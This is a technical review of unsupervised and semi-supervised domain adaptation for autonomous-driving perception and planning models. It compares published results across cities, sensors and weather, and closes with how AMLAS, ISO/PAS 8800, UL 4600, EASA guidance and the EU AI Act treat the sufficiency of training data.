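Once the classifier can do no better than chance at telling source features from target features, a detector trained on source features should also work on target features. This fails if the same features have different correct labels in the two domains, as the example from Zhao and colleagues showed.

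*Align and Distill* (Kay, Haucke and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt five earlier adaptation methods in one framework to compare them fairly. The methods used alignment, self-training or both. They were tested on three shifts: from clear street scenes to the same scenes with artificial fog, from a video game to real streets, and from sonar images of fish in one river to those in another. The unadapted detector received the same strong image distortions and weight averaging as the adapted ones.

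These additions raised the unadapted detector's score on the foggy scenes by 7.2 points, even though its training images contained no fog. Earlier papers had credited such gains to adaptation. The fair baseline beat all five earlier methods on the shift from a video game to real streets. None of the methods beat a fairly trained in-domain detector on any of the three shifts, although several papers had reported that theirs did.

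Kay and colleagues also tested alignment and self-training, separately and together, on the foggy scenes. The detector scored 59.1 with neither, 61.7 with alignment, 63.7 with self-training and 63.9 with both. Because alignment added only 0.2 points to self-training and made training less stable, they left it out of their own method, ALDI++. On fog, ALDI++ came within 0.4 points of the in-domain detector.

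Artificial fog is an easy case because the streets, cars and camera stay the same. Kay and colleagues also point out that they used labelled target data to choose settings, as all previous work in the field had, so these scores are upper bounds.

Adaptation also helped less with stronger networks. With a vision transformer, only ALDI++ and one earlier method still improved on the unadapted detector in the fog test. An unadapted transformer beat every adapted detector that used the older network.

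### Real shifts outside driving

In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested adaptation on eight datasets with real shifts, such as new hospitals, countries and farms. They used labelled data from a separate validation domain to choose the methods' settings, which is closer to what a developer without target labels could do. Most methods did no better than ordinary training on the source data. The table shows three of the tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

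| Method | Land use from satellite images, worst region | Tumours, new hospital | Detecting wheat heads, new fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.8 | 82.0 | 50.5 |
| Adversarial alignment | 34.6 | 68.4 | not tested |
| Pseudo-labels, updated constantly | 33.7 | 67.7 | 42.7 |
| Pseudo-labels, updated rarely | 37.8 | 86.7 | 49.3 |
| Pretraining on unlabelled images | 36.3 | 91.4 | not tested |

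On the satellite images, the score was 34.8 without adaptation and 37.8 with the best adaptation method. A model trained with the true labels of the "unlabelled" images scored 58.7, so the best method closed 13% of the gap. The tumour scores are rough, since most varied by several points between training runs.

Constantly updating the pseudo-labels lowered the score on all three tasks. If the teacher finishes training on the source labels before it labels new data, the student has fewer early mistakes to copy. Neither kind of pseudo-label helped on wheat detection, which is the closest of these tasks to finding cars because the model draws boxes.

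Sagawa and colleagues ran the same methods on a standard benchmark that shifts from photographs to sketches. All but one beat ordinary training there, so success on that shift was a poor predictor of success on the real shifts.

### Generating images in the target's style

Developers can change the training images instead of the features. An image-translation network makes a source image look as if it came from the target, and the developers keep the original labels. Redrawing SUV recordings for a small car's cameras works similarly, but changes the viewpoint instead of the style.

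CityGen, by Qian and colleagues, generates new images with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it. To adapt models from Singapore to Boston, it works as follows:

1. Draw the lanes and the labelled 3D boxes of a Singapore scene as outlines in each camera's view.
2. Have a vision-language model describe the look of unlabelled Boston videos.
3. Generate images that follow the outlines and match a Boston description.
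4. Train the driving model on the generated images first, then on the real Singapore images.

The in-domain reference is again the model trained on both cities, with its larger training set.

| Task | Unadapted | With CityGen | Trained on both cities | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (mAP) | 10.2 | 13.1 | 16.5 | 46% |
| Overhead map (IoU) | 43.5 | 50.8 | 76.0 | 23% |
| Planned path, error (m) | 1.045 | 0.984 | 0.871 | 35% |
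| Planned path, collisions (%) | 0.442 | 0.350 | 0.373 | 133% |

The collision figure of 133% comes from three rates that differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, so small changes in the rates have a large effect on that percentage. It therefore doesn't show that generated images are better than real Boston data.

Some of the gain came from extra variety in the training images. When Qian and colleagues described Singapore instead of Boston in the second step, detection still rose from 10.2 to 11.2. Measured from 11.2, the Boston descriptions closed 35% of the gap. However, the planner's error with the Singapore descriptions was 1.169 m, which was worse than with no generated images.

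CityGen can only correct for differences in how cities look. Its generated scenes keep Singapore's road layouts, left-hand traffic and box sizes so that the labels still fit. This may explain why it closed the smallest share of the gap for the overhead map, which depends heavily on the shape of the roads.

### Teaching a planner from stored examples

*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) applied self-training to planners. Its teacher stores about 7,000 typical driving situations, each with a path a human driver took. For a new scene, it finds similar stored situations, blends their paths and estimates how uncertain the result is. The planner then trains on the blended paths, with more weight on those with lower estimated uncertainty.

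The planner SparseDrive, trained in Boston, had an average path error of 0.904 m in Singapore. Adaptation on unlabelled Singapore images reduced it to 0.711 m, and fine-tuning on recorded human paths from Singapore reduced it to 0.544 m. Adaptation therefore achieved 54% of the improvement from fine-tuning.

But training with the same teacher on Boston data alone had already reduced the error to 0.791 m. Adding the unlabelled Singapore images reduced it to 0.711 m, while combining the teacher with the Singapore paths reduced it to 0.492 m. When all three models use the teacher, the unlabelled images therefore closed only (0.791 − 0.711)/(0.791 − 0.492), or 27%, of the gap. The same comparison from Singapore to Boston gives 53%.

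Results for a second planner, VAD, show how a weak reference distorts the measure. Ordinary fine-tuning on Singapore paths reduced its error only from 1.245 to 1.193 m, while adaptation without labels reduced it to 1.025 m, so the formula gives a recovery of 423%. When all three models include the teacher, the formula gives 66%.

For a planner, the label is the path a human driver took, which any manually driven car can record. Yasarla and colleagues found that using a random 5% of the Singapore training samples, with their human paths, reduced SparseDrive's error to 0.707 m. Adaptation without labels gave about the same error.

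### Adapting during operation

The methods so far need recordings from the new domain before the vehicle operates there. Test-time adaptation instead changes the model while it runs. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* describes such a method, which repeats four steps at each new camera frame:

1. Measure how undecided the model is about the objects it sees. A score of 0.5 for "car" counts as undecided, while scores near 0 or 1 count as confident.
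2. Compare the car's current position with the position that the model predicts for this moment from an earlier frame.
3. Adjust a small set of parameters to reduce both the indecision and the position error. In SparseDrive, these are 7,680 of 86 million parameters.
4. Keep the parameters close to their recent average, and undo the change if it doesn't reduce the position error.

For SparseDrive, this takes about 18 milliseconds per frame. The researchers applied it to the Boston-trained planner from the earlier comparison, in the same three districts of Singapore. The reference is the planner's performance in Boston, where its path error was 0.61 m and its collision rate was 0.01%.

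| Measure | Holland Village | One-North | Queenstown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path error before adaptation (m) | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| Path error after adaptation (m) | 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Share of path error recovered | 9.9% | 35.6% | 21.3% |
| Collisions before adaptation (%) | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Collisions after adaptation (%) | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Share of collisions recovered | 8.0% | 45.5% | 44.4% |

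Adaptation helped least in Holland Village, where the planner was worst. The collision rate there remained 47 times the Boston rate.

The recovered shares only approximate how much of the gap adaptation closed, because the reference is the planner's score in Boston rather than the score of a Singapore-trained planner in the same district. If Singapore's streets are harder for any planner, the true gap is smaller and adaptation closed a larger share of it. For example, if a locally trained planner had an error of 0.80 m in One-North, the share would be 62%.

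A more serious problem is the source of the position signal. The test used recorded drives, so the car's position was where a human driver had taken it. After a short delay, the planner therefore received the information that labels would contain, which is how people drive in Singapore. In operation, the car would follow the planner's own path. If the planner consistently steered towards the wrong lane, the car would go there, and its position would match the plan, so the comparison would not reveal the mistake.

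The researchers tested several planners driving a simulated car on ten routes, with heavy image noise instead of a new city. For SparseDriveV2, adaptation raised the driving score from 40.6 to 45.3, compared with 82.6 for clean images. The car still collided on eight of the ten routes.

Recovery also takes time. In the tests with image noise on recorded drives, adaptation recovered nothing in the first five frames of a scene, and the method reset to the original parameters at each new scene. Without the safeguards in the fourth step, SparseDrive's error at one stage was higher than with no adaptation, a recovery of −27.5%.

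### Learning from the new city's map

NOMAD, from *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), uses no recordings of human driving in the new city. It starts with a driving policy that imitates human drivers in the old city and trains it in a simulation built from the new city's lane map, speed limits and traffic density. The same policy drives every car in the simulation. The policy earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. A further penalty keeps it close to the original human-like policy.

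The Boston policy reached its goal in 42% of simulated Singapore scenes. After practice on Singapore's map, selected versions of it succeeded in 87% to 94%. A policy that imitated human drivers in 3,200 Singapore scenes reached only 55%. The gap-closed formula therefore gives more than 300%, because imitation from so few examples is a poor reference. A policy that Wang and colleagues trained with both the Singapore drives and simulated practice did only slightly better than NOMAD.

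Most of the improvement came from the car leaving the road less often, in 0.9% of scenes instead of 36.0%. The share of scenes with a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The same amount of practice on Boston's map helped much less in Singapore. A lane map records the direction of traffic, so it can correct a concept shift, such as driving on the other side of the road, that unlabelled images may not reveal.

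The simulation gives the policy the positions of nearby cars and lanes directly, so the result doesn't apply to perception errors caused by new cameras, lidars or weather. In the main test, the policy also controlled all the other moving vehicles, which probably made their behaviour easier to handle than that of real Singapore drivers. Wang and colleagues note that local driving customs are hard to learn from a map, and they present the method as a cheaper way to adapt, not as proof that a car is ready to operate.

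### How adaptation makes a model worse

In self-training, the student learns from the teacher's wrong pseudo-labels and passes the errors back to the teacher. Missed objects are just as harmful, because a pedestrian without a box counts as background. If the teacher detects only 70% of pedestrians in snow, the student is trained to treat the other 30% as background. Such errors can affect one class more than another. In the test by Tanaka and colleagues, pseudo-labels improved bus detection but harmed pedestrian detection.

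Experiments by Kay and colleagues suggest two ways to limit this. When they only flipped and rescaled the student's foggy images, self-training scored 52.6, below the unadapted detector's 59.1. When they also changed the colours and erased patches, it scored 63.1. Labelled source images also keep the student from drifting. Without them, the score fell from 64.5 to 59.3, removing almost all the benefit of adaptation.

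Minimising a model's indecision during operation carries a similar risk, because the model can become more decided by raising a wrong answer's score from 0.6 to 0.95. When the planner UniAD was tested under image noise with all the safeguards but only the position signal, its path error fell but its collision rate rose. The researchers needed both signals to improve both results.

Feature alignment has a different weakness. Perfectly aligned features make a model give each answer equally often in both domains, as the earlier example with cyclists illustrated. The extreme case is a class that is absent from the target. If trams make up 10% of the labelled objects in the source city and the model recognises them all, it also labels 10% of the objects as trams in a city that has none.

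The same applies to sizes. A detector that is accurate on Waymo and uses perfectly aligned features would predict Waymo's average car length, 4.80 m, in Karlsruhe too, where the true average is 3.89 m. Perfect alignment would also remove the partial correction that an unadapted detector can make by responding to the different laser points, as the Karlsruhe detector did when it enlarged its boxes in America.

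A result from Sagawa and colleagues fits this explanation. When they predicted household wealth in new countries from satellite images, adversarial alignment lowered the correlation with the true values from 0.49 to 0.33. Wealth differs between countries, so the distribution of labels probably changed. But the study didn't isolate label shift as the cause, and self-training also lowered the correlation on this task.

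## Can an adaptation result replace labelled data from the new domain?

Adaptation can partly replace labelled data for training by reducing the number of labelled frames that a developer needs to train a good model for a new domain. It can't replace the labels needed to check that the model is good there, because researchers measure adaptation results with labels from the target domain. A small labelled sample helps with both training and testing, and after a large shift it can improve a model far more than adaptation without labels does.

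### The case for training without new labels

If adaptation worked as well as labels, a developer could start operating in a new region soon after a few cars had recorded unlabelled data there.

Adaptation can sometimes nearly replace labelled data from the new domain. *Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation Using Target-Oriented Domain Augmentation for 3D Object Detection* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares several lidar methods for adapting from nuScenes to KITTI. The unadapted detector scored 17.9 for cars, the best label-free method scored 66.6, and a detector trained on KITTI's labels scored 73.5. Label-free adaptation therefore closed 88% of the gap. The paper's own method, which also used 1% of KITTI's labels, scored only 2 points more than the best label-free method.

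Adaptation can also protect against a poor choice of source data. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, trained models to assign a class to every pixel of a street image. Their source data were three computer-generated datasets, and their target was Cityscapes, which shows mostly German streets. When they replaced one of the three with another, mean IoU (averaged over the classes) fell by 3.8 points for the unadapted model and only 0.7 for the adapted one.

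However, the benefit disappeared when the real source data was varied. With only the American dataset BDD100K as the source, adaptation raised the score from 77.7 to 80.3. Adding labelled images from two other datasets raised the unadapted model's score to 83.0, and adaptation then lowered it to 82.7. Labelled data from elsewhere therefore helped more than unlabelled data from the target domain. All these models began with pretraining on a huge collection of general images, which probably left less for adaptation to correct.

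Gains across countries can also be small. *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* (2022) reports that the best method closed about 31% of the gap in one object recognition test and about 17% in another.

### The score depends on the labels

The earlier result that self-training closed 75% of the gap from Waymo to KITTI combines three scores, each of which requires KITTI's labels. The researchers had those labels but kept them out of training. A developer entering an unlabelled city can run the same procedure but can't calculate any of the three scores. Labelling a test set would solve this, but then adaptation wouldn't have replaced the labels. Without a test set, the developer can only assume that the 75% measured in Karlsruhe, where KITTI was recorded, applies to the new city. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels also depend on assumptions that only labels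 can check.

Many published scores also come from the same target images that the model adapted to. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) pointed this out in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation: A Reality Check* and measured the difference on two standard benchmarks. Accuracy was 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points lower on new images from the target domain, so this flaw is small compared with the next one.

### Choosing settings without labels

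An adaptation method has many settings, such as the learning rate, the weight of each training objective and when to stop training. Without labels from the new domain, a developer may choose poor settings for a good method.

Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 adaptation papers published between 2015 and 2021. Of the 35 with official code, 30 used all the target labels to choose settings. Six papers named one of three label-free selection methods, but the code for five used target labels instead.

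The researchers then retested the algorithms, trying 100 random settings for each algorithm and task. Even when they used labels to choose the settings, the gains were smaller than published ones. On the OfficeHome benchmark, the best algorithm beat the unadapted model by at most 12.7 points, compared with 32.5 in papers from 2021. Choosing settings without labels reduced accuracy further, by an average of 1.2 to 57.8 points, depending on the algorithm and the selection score.

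Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) ran a larger comparison in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, saving a million versions of models trained with ten algorithms on 31 image-classification tasks. The best score for choosing among them without labels measured how well groups of images with similar features inside the model matched the predicted classes. With the best algorithm, models chosen by this score had an average accuracy of 68.6%, only 2.3 points below models chosen with labels.

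Other combinations did much worse. On 12 tasks involving photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art, six of the ten algorithms were no better than the unadapted model, because the unadapted model had the highest selection score. One of the six, a standard feature-aligning method, gained almost 10 points from clip art to photographs when labels were used to choose the model, but gained nothing without them.

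A loss of 2.3 points might be acceptable, but the researchers needed target labels to identify the best combination. They also excluded one digit-recognition task from the ranking as an outlier. On that task, the top-ranked combination lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 49.9%, although the same algorithm could have reached 69.0% with settings chosen using labels. A developer without labels couldn't tell which of these outcomes had occurred.

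Recent work still uses labels to choose a model. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) compares results using the accuracy of each competing method's best version, as judged by target labels. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) describes the choice of model as unresolved and relies on a separate labelled set.

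*Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) makes some progress. It uses several selection scores to choose versions of each algorithm, combines the predictions of those versions into a reference, and judges candidates by their agreement with it. This worked better than any single score across seven transfers between sets of brain scans or chest X-rays. But agreement still can't reveal an error that all the candidates share.

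### From one new domain to the next

Success in one target domain is weak evidence of success in another. The self-training method ST3D closed between 17% and 75% of the gap in the four transfers tabulated earlier, and did worst from Waymo to nuScenes. Using a newer detector and a different scoring rule, Kim and colleagues reported a figure of 3% for that transfer. A developer could have predicted that nuScenes's sparser lidar would make the transfer harder, but not by how much.

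A few successes are weak evidence that adaptation will work on the next transfer. ST3D's four results have a mean of 48% and a standard deviation of 27 points. The 95% prediction interval for a fifth transfer, calculated as in the section on test sets, runs from −48% to 143%, so it includes both serious harm and full recovery. This interval understates the uncertainty, because the four transfers share datasets and aren't independent.

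*Unsupervised Collaborative Domain Adaptation for Driving Scene Parsing* (2026) adapts models to Cityscapes and then tests them on two other datasets without further adaptation. Its method did better on those datasets than methods that adapt a single source model. This shows that one adapted model works relatively well elsewhere, but not that repeating the procedure in a third city would produce a good model for that city.

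Developers would have to test an adaptation procedure itself before using it as evidence about an unlabelled domain. They would have to fix the algorithm, its settings and the stopping rule in advance, apply them to a series of new domains similar to those the company plans to enter, and use labels only to score the results. If the adapted models met the accuracy requirement in all of 29 independent domains, the company could claim with 95% confidence that the procedure succeeds in at least 90% of such domains, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. To save effort, it could treat cities it has already labelled as if they were new. But up to one new city in ten might still fail, and the company would need labels to find out which.

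### A few labels instead of none

Semi-supervised adaptation uses labelled source data, unlabelled target data and a small labelled sample from the target. *SSDA3D* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2022) tested this on the difficult move from Waymo to nuScenes, and Kim and colleagues later improved on its results with TODA. The table gives average precision for cars, with boxes matched by the distance between their centres. The unadapted detector scored 42.6, and adaptation without target labels reached 43.7.

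| Labelled nuScenes frames | Trained on these frames alone | Simply combined with Waymo's data | SSDA3D | TODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | failed | 50.3 | 62.0 | 69.7 |
| 282 | 37.2 | 51.4 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| 1,407 | 61.0 | 57.7 | 76.2 | 79.0 |
| 2,813 | 65.6 | 59.4 | 78.8 | 79.3 |
| 28,130 (all) | 78.4 | 66.5 | 79.8 | not tested |

With 28 labelled frames, TODA closed 76% of a gap that label-free adaptation had barely changed. Simply adding the frames to Waymo's data helped much less, because the far larger Waymo dataset dominated training. Both newer methods instead build scenes that combine part of a Waymo scan with part of a nuScenes scan. TODA also thins out Waymo's scans to match the nuScenes lidar.

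Most of SSDA3D's improvement came from combining old and new labels. With 1,407 labelled frames, it scored 74.5 before using any unlabelled frames and 76.2 afterwards. Without Waymo's data, it scored 65.4. Unlabelled frames helped TODA more, raising its score from 71.2 to 75.6 with 282 labelled frames.

The figures somewhat understate the work involved. Wang and colleagues spread their labelled frames evenly over the whole nuScenes training set, so a developer would still have to record widely before labelling a few frames from each drive. Labelling 28 consecutive frames would almost certainly help less. Both teams also used many more nuScenes labels to compare settings than their smallest training samples contained. The scoring rule ignores box size, so it can hide the main error found in the Karlsruhe detector. Under KITTI's stricter rule, TODA with 282 frames closed 73% of the gap instead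 of 92%.

Active adaptation chooses which frames to label. *TC-ADA* (Yan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) ranks unlabelled street images to select ones that are typical of many others, differ from each other and contain rare classes. Annotators label the highest-ranked images in a single round. When adapting from Cityscapes to the bad-weather dataset ACDC, training with 25 labelled images out of 1,600 gave a mean IoU of 77.7, the same as training with all 1,600. For the geographically varied Mapillary dataset, 140 labelled images out of 18,000 gave 79.2, compared with 80.0 for all of them. The strongest competing method that used randomly chosen images reached 72.7 on ACDC and 77.3 on Mapillary. That method also trained differently, so the choice of images explains only part of its lower scores.

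Adaptation is still useful when some labels are available. When Englert and colleagues added 186 labelled Cityscapes images to their varied source data, the score from ordinary training rose only from 83.0 to 83.5. Adaptation with the same labels scored 84.7, the same as training on all the Cityscapes labels.

Musgrave and colleagues argue that developers who have any target labels should train on them rather than use them to choose between models. That may give the best model, but a safety case needs some labels that played no part in training. In the table, going from 28 to 282 training frames added 6 points to TODA's score, and going from 282 to 2,813 added fewer than 4. After the first few hundred frames, further labels may therefore be more valuable for testing than for training.

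Developers need a separate random sample for testing, because the images that an active method selects over-represent rare classes by design.

### A valid interval from few labels and many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference makes a small random test sample more informative. A second model labels a large number of frames, and human labels on a few of them correct its average error. *PERRY* (2025) gives the basic formula for estimating an average:

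estimate = average machine label on the N unlabelled frames + average of (human label − machine label) on the n labelled frames

Suppose a developer wants to know how often an adapted detector misses at least one road user in a new city. A larger model, too slow to run in the car, checks the detector's output in 51,000 frames, and annotators check a random 1,000 of those frames. These numbers are invented.

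| | Machine reports a miss | Machine reports no miss |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator finds a miss | 60 | 20 |
| Annotator finds no miss | 10 | 910 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. In the 1,000 labelled frames, annotators find misses in 8.0% and the machine in 7.0%, so the correction is +1.0 point.
2. In the other 50,000 frames, the machine reports misses in 7.4%. The corrected estimate is 8.4%.
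3. The difference between human and machine labels has a variance of 0.0299, and the machine labels on the 50,000 frames have a variance of 0.0685. The standard error is √(0.0299/1,000 + 0.0685/50,000), or 0.56 points, which gives a 95% interval of ±1.1 points.

| Labels used | Estimated share of frames with a miss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Machine only | 7.4% | 7.2% to 7.6% |
| 1,000 human labels only | 8.0% | 6.3% to 9.7% |
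| Both | 8.4% | 7.3% to 9.5% |

It would take about 2,400 human-labelled frames to get an interval as narrow as the combined one from human labels alone. The machine-only interval is much narrower than either, but it is misleading because it does not account for the machine's errors. In every application that *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reports, such uncorrected intervals missed the true value.

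Poor machine labels can make the basic estimate less precise than one based on human labels alone. A more general version therefore multiplies the machine labels by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. Setting λ = 1 gives the formula above, and λ = 0 uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the machine labels are biased. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) choose λ from the data and find that the resulting estimate is essentially never worse than one based on human labels alone.

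The method needs no assumption about how the old and new domains relate, but it requires the labelled frames to be a random sample of the target. Both the labelled and unlabelled frames should come from many drives, and the calculation has to allow for the design effect. The second model must not have trained on the labels used for the correction. If there are too few labels to set some aside, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) offers a way to use the same labels for training and correction. The formula estimates averages over frames, so it doesn't apply directly to mAP.

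Rare failures remain a problem because the interval is only approximately valid in small samples. Suppose the detector and the larger model both miss the same kind of pedestrian, who appears in 0.1% of frames. A random sample of 1,000 frames has a 37% chance of containing none of these cases, and the correction would then leave them out.

### Use in a safety case

An adaptation result can justify a developer's choice of training method. It can support a claim about accuracy in the new domain under stricter conditions:

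- The developer fixes the adapted model before scoring it. If the model continues to adapt during operation, the score describes an earlier version.
- The test labels come from a random sample of drives in the new domain, and the developer didn't use those drives for adaptation or for choosing settings.
- Every stratum in the claim has its own labelled sample. Labels from August can't support a claim about January.
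- The sample is large enough for the required failure rate. A thousand frames can test whether a detector misses something in fewer than 10% of frames, but not in fewer than one in a million.

The evidence for the claim then comes from the test labels, not from the adaptation method. Results from other domains can help the developer decide how many frames to label and where to expect trouble.

Without labels from the new domain, an adaptation result can't support the claim that the data are sufficient for that domain, however much of the performance gap the method closed elsewhere. It also can't rule out concept shift, which unlabelled images may not reveal.

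## What do standards and laws ask of the data?

The main standards and laws for AI in vehicles and aircraft require data that match the conditions of use, but none sets a number for how close the match must be. Most are voluntary. The exception is the European Union's AI Act, but its data rules don't apply directly to cars or aircraft, and they don't take effect for any system until December 2027.

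### Four properties of data in AMLAS

AMLAS, the guidance that contains the data sufficiency argument, tells developers to write requirements for four properties of their data:

- Relevance is how closely the data match the intended conditions of use. In one example, every sample must assume a sensor position representative of the one on the vehicle.
- Completeness is how much of the expected variation the data cover. For a road-sign classifier, AMLAS lists seven kinds of weather, including light and heavy snow.
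- Accuracy is how correctly the samples and labels reflect the real world. For an earthquake detector, data from several sensors and locations can reveal that one sensor has drifted.
- Balance is how the samples are distributed, over environmental conditions as well as classes. A dataset with equal numbers of cars and pedestrians could still show all its pedestrians in summer.

In separate guidance from the University of York, balance concerns only the dataset, while completeness compares the dataset with the intended operating conditions. A dataset with equal amounts of spring, summer and autumn data is balanced, but it is incomplete for a car that also drives in winter.

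According to AMLAS, the sensor example is meant to exclude very high or very low viewpoints, such as aerial images. A camera half a metre lower than the old one might well pass that check. But in the CamShift simulation, a similar change reduced some detectors' accuracy far more than others', so whether old recordings are "representative" depends on the detector as well as the data.

Completeness quickly becomes impractical. The road-sign example has 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. Three countries and two camera rigs would raise that to 101,136. According to AMLAS, most practical systems can't cover every combination, so developers should identify the gaps and explain why they don't matter. It sets no minimum number of samples per combination, so a single image of a sign in heavy snow could count as coverage.

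AMLAS comes closest to addressing geographic shift in a medical example. Developers who use American hospital data for a British system should state how populations, policies and equipment differ, and how the differences affect the data's validity. A carmaker could do the same for vehicles, road signs and cameras. AMLAS doesn't require developers to measure the effect of such differences, but it does require separate tests of the finished model, because good data alone can't guarantee that the model meets its safety requirements.

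### Standards for road vehicles

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, in 2024. It treats a dataset much like a component of the car, with its own requirements, verification and safety analysis. The data should be complete and representative of the inputs the AI system is meant to handle. A developer who moves a camera would therefore need to show that the old recordings still represent the new inputs, but the document sets no general threshold for this.

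UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is organised around the safety case. It lists topics the developer must address, including the ODD and the data for training and testing, and requires an independent assessment. It deliberately sets no pass mark for performance, so the developer decides what is acceptable and defends that choice in the safety case. Developers are also expected to choose indicators that would reveal a false assumption during operation, which could be one about a new city or season.

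Both documents are voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes them compulsory.

### Aviation

EASA's concept paper separates the operational domain of a whole system from the ODD of its AI component. The component's ODD must also guide the selection, collection and preparation of data (Werner, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*). It could therefore include the camera's position and image brightness as well as the weather and the airports. However, EASA specifies certain properties of the ODD but gives developers no format or method for defining it (Werner, 2025, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*).

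In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA calls for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain. The evidence includes robustness tests and controls on how developers collect, select and label data and how representative the data are.

Current aviation guidance also doesn't explain how to derive a model's performance requirements from a permitted failure rate, as Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. Pai's example is a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight, or about one sign in 5,000 at an average of two signs per flight.

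Suppose the system, which checks 12 images of each sign, must find the sign in at least six of them. If misses in different images were independent, a miss rate of 12% per image would keep the overall miss rate within the limit. But if one sign in 1,000 has a local design that the model never recognises, the system misses that sign in all 12 images, and its overall miss rate is at least five times the limit. The average miss rate per image rises by less than 0.1 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal the problem.

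EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* adds that the proposal prepares for AI that assists people or works with them in a team, so fully autonomous aircraft appear to be outside its scope. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation. The proposals themselves impose no obligations.

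### Article 10 of the AI Act

Under Article 10(4) of the AI Act, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, datasets must take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which a system is intended to be used, but only to the extent that the intended purpose requires. The article does not mention seasons or sensors. Winter presumably belongs to the contextual setting and the camera's position to the functional one, but a developer could dispute either reading.

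Other parts of the article require data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as complete as possible for the intended purpose. Developers must also identify gaps that prevent compliance and how to address them. They may meet the quality criteria with a combination of datasets, which is practical but can make missing conditions easy to overlook. Data from snowy days in Finland and dry nights in Spain cover snow and darkness, but not snow at night. In the simulated driving tests by Mallak and Maalouf, the loss from two changes together often differed greatly from the sum of the separate losses.

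The European Commission's *Article 42* page states that a system is presumed to comply with Article 10(4) if its developers have trained and tested it on data "reflecting" the setting of use. The presumption doesn't depend on the test score, because a separate article covers accuracy. It also doesn't specify how to show that data reflect a setting.

### Which systems the AI Act reaches

Article 10 applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and AI safety components in products under the EU laws listed in Annex I. Section B of Annex I, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* reproduces, includes vehicle approval laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirms that only a few of the Act's articles apply to Section B products, and Article 10 is not among them.

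| System | Does Article 10 apply? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside cameras used as a safety component in traffic management | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in a medical device | Directly, though the Commission may limit overlapping duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Self-driving car | Only through future vehicle rules | No date for those rules |
| Aircraft | Only through future aviation rules | No date for those rules |
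| High-risk AI in machinery, including many robots | Through new requirements in machinery law | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's high-risk requirements might reach cars through vehicle safety rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 109* page, the Commission must take those requirements "into account" when it adopts certain new rules under the EU's vehicle safety regulation. This binds the Commission, not carmakers, and doesn't guarantee that the vehicle rules will repeat Article 10(4).

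Aviation is treated the same way. In the text of Annex I reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the entry for aviation safety law covers only unmanned aircraft and their equipment. But the Commission must take the AI Act into account in aviation rules more widely, and the 2026 amendment extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation.

The rule for machinery is stronger. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the June text of the same amendment, moves machinery into Section B but requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements that reflect those of the AI Act. Warehouse robots may therefore face binding data requirements before self-driving cars do.

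The dates in the table match the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them, partly because the technical standards meant to help developers comply were late. Most systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include the roadside cameras, must comply by 2 August 2030.

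The Commission is already required to consider the AI Act in vehicle and aviation rules. The amendment also lets EU countries permit real-world tests of Section B systems to check them against the Act's requirements. Such tests could provide the local evidence missing from recordings made elsewhere.

### What the documents leave to the developer

The table compares what each document asks for. It leaves out rules on changes after approval.

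| Document | Coverage of conditions | Measured result for each condition | Limit on the remaining difference | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Yes | Partly, through performance and robustness tests | Written justification, no number | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes | Left to the developer | No general number | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 | Yes | Left to the safety case | Developer chooses what to monitor | Voluntary |
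| EASA concept paper | Yes | Not for each condition | Generalisation bound, valid only if operation matches the test data | None |
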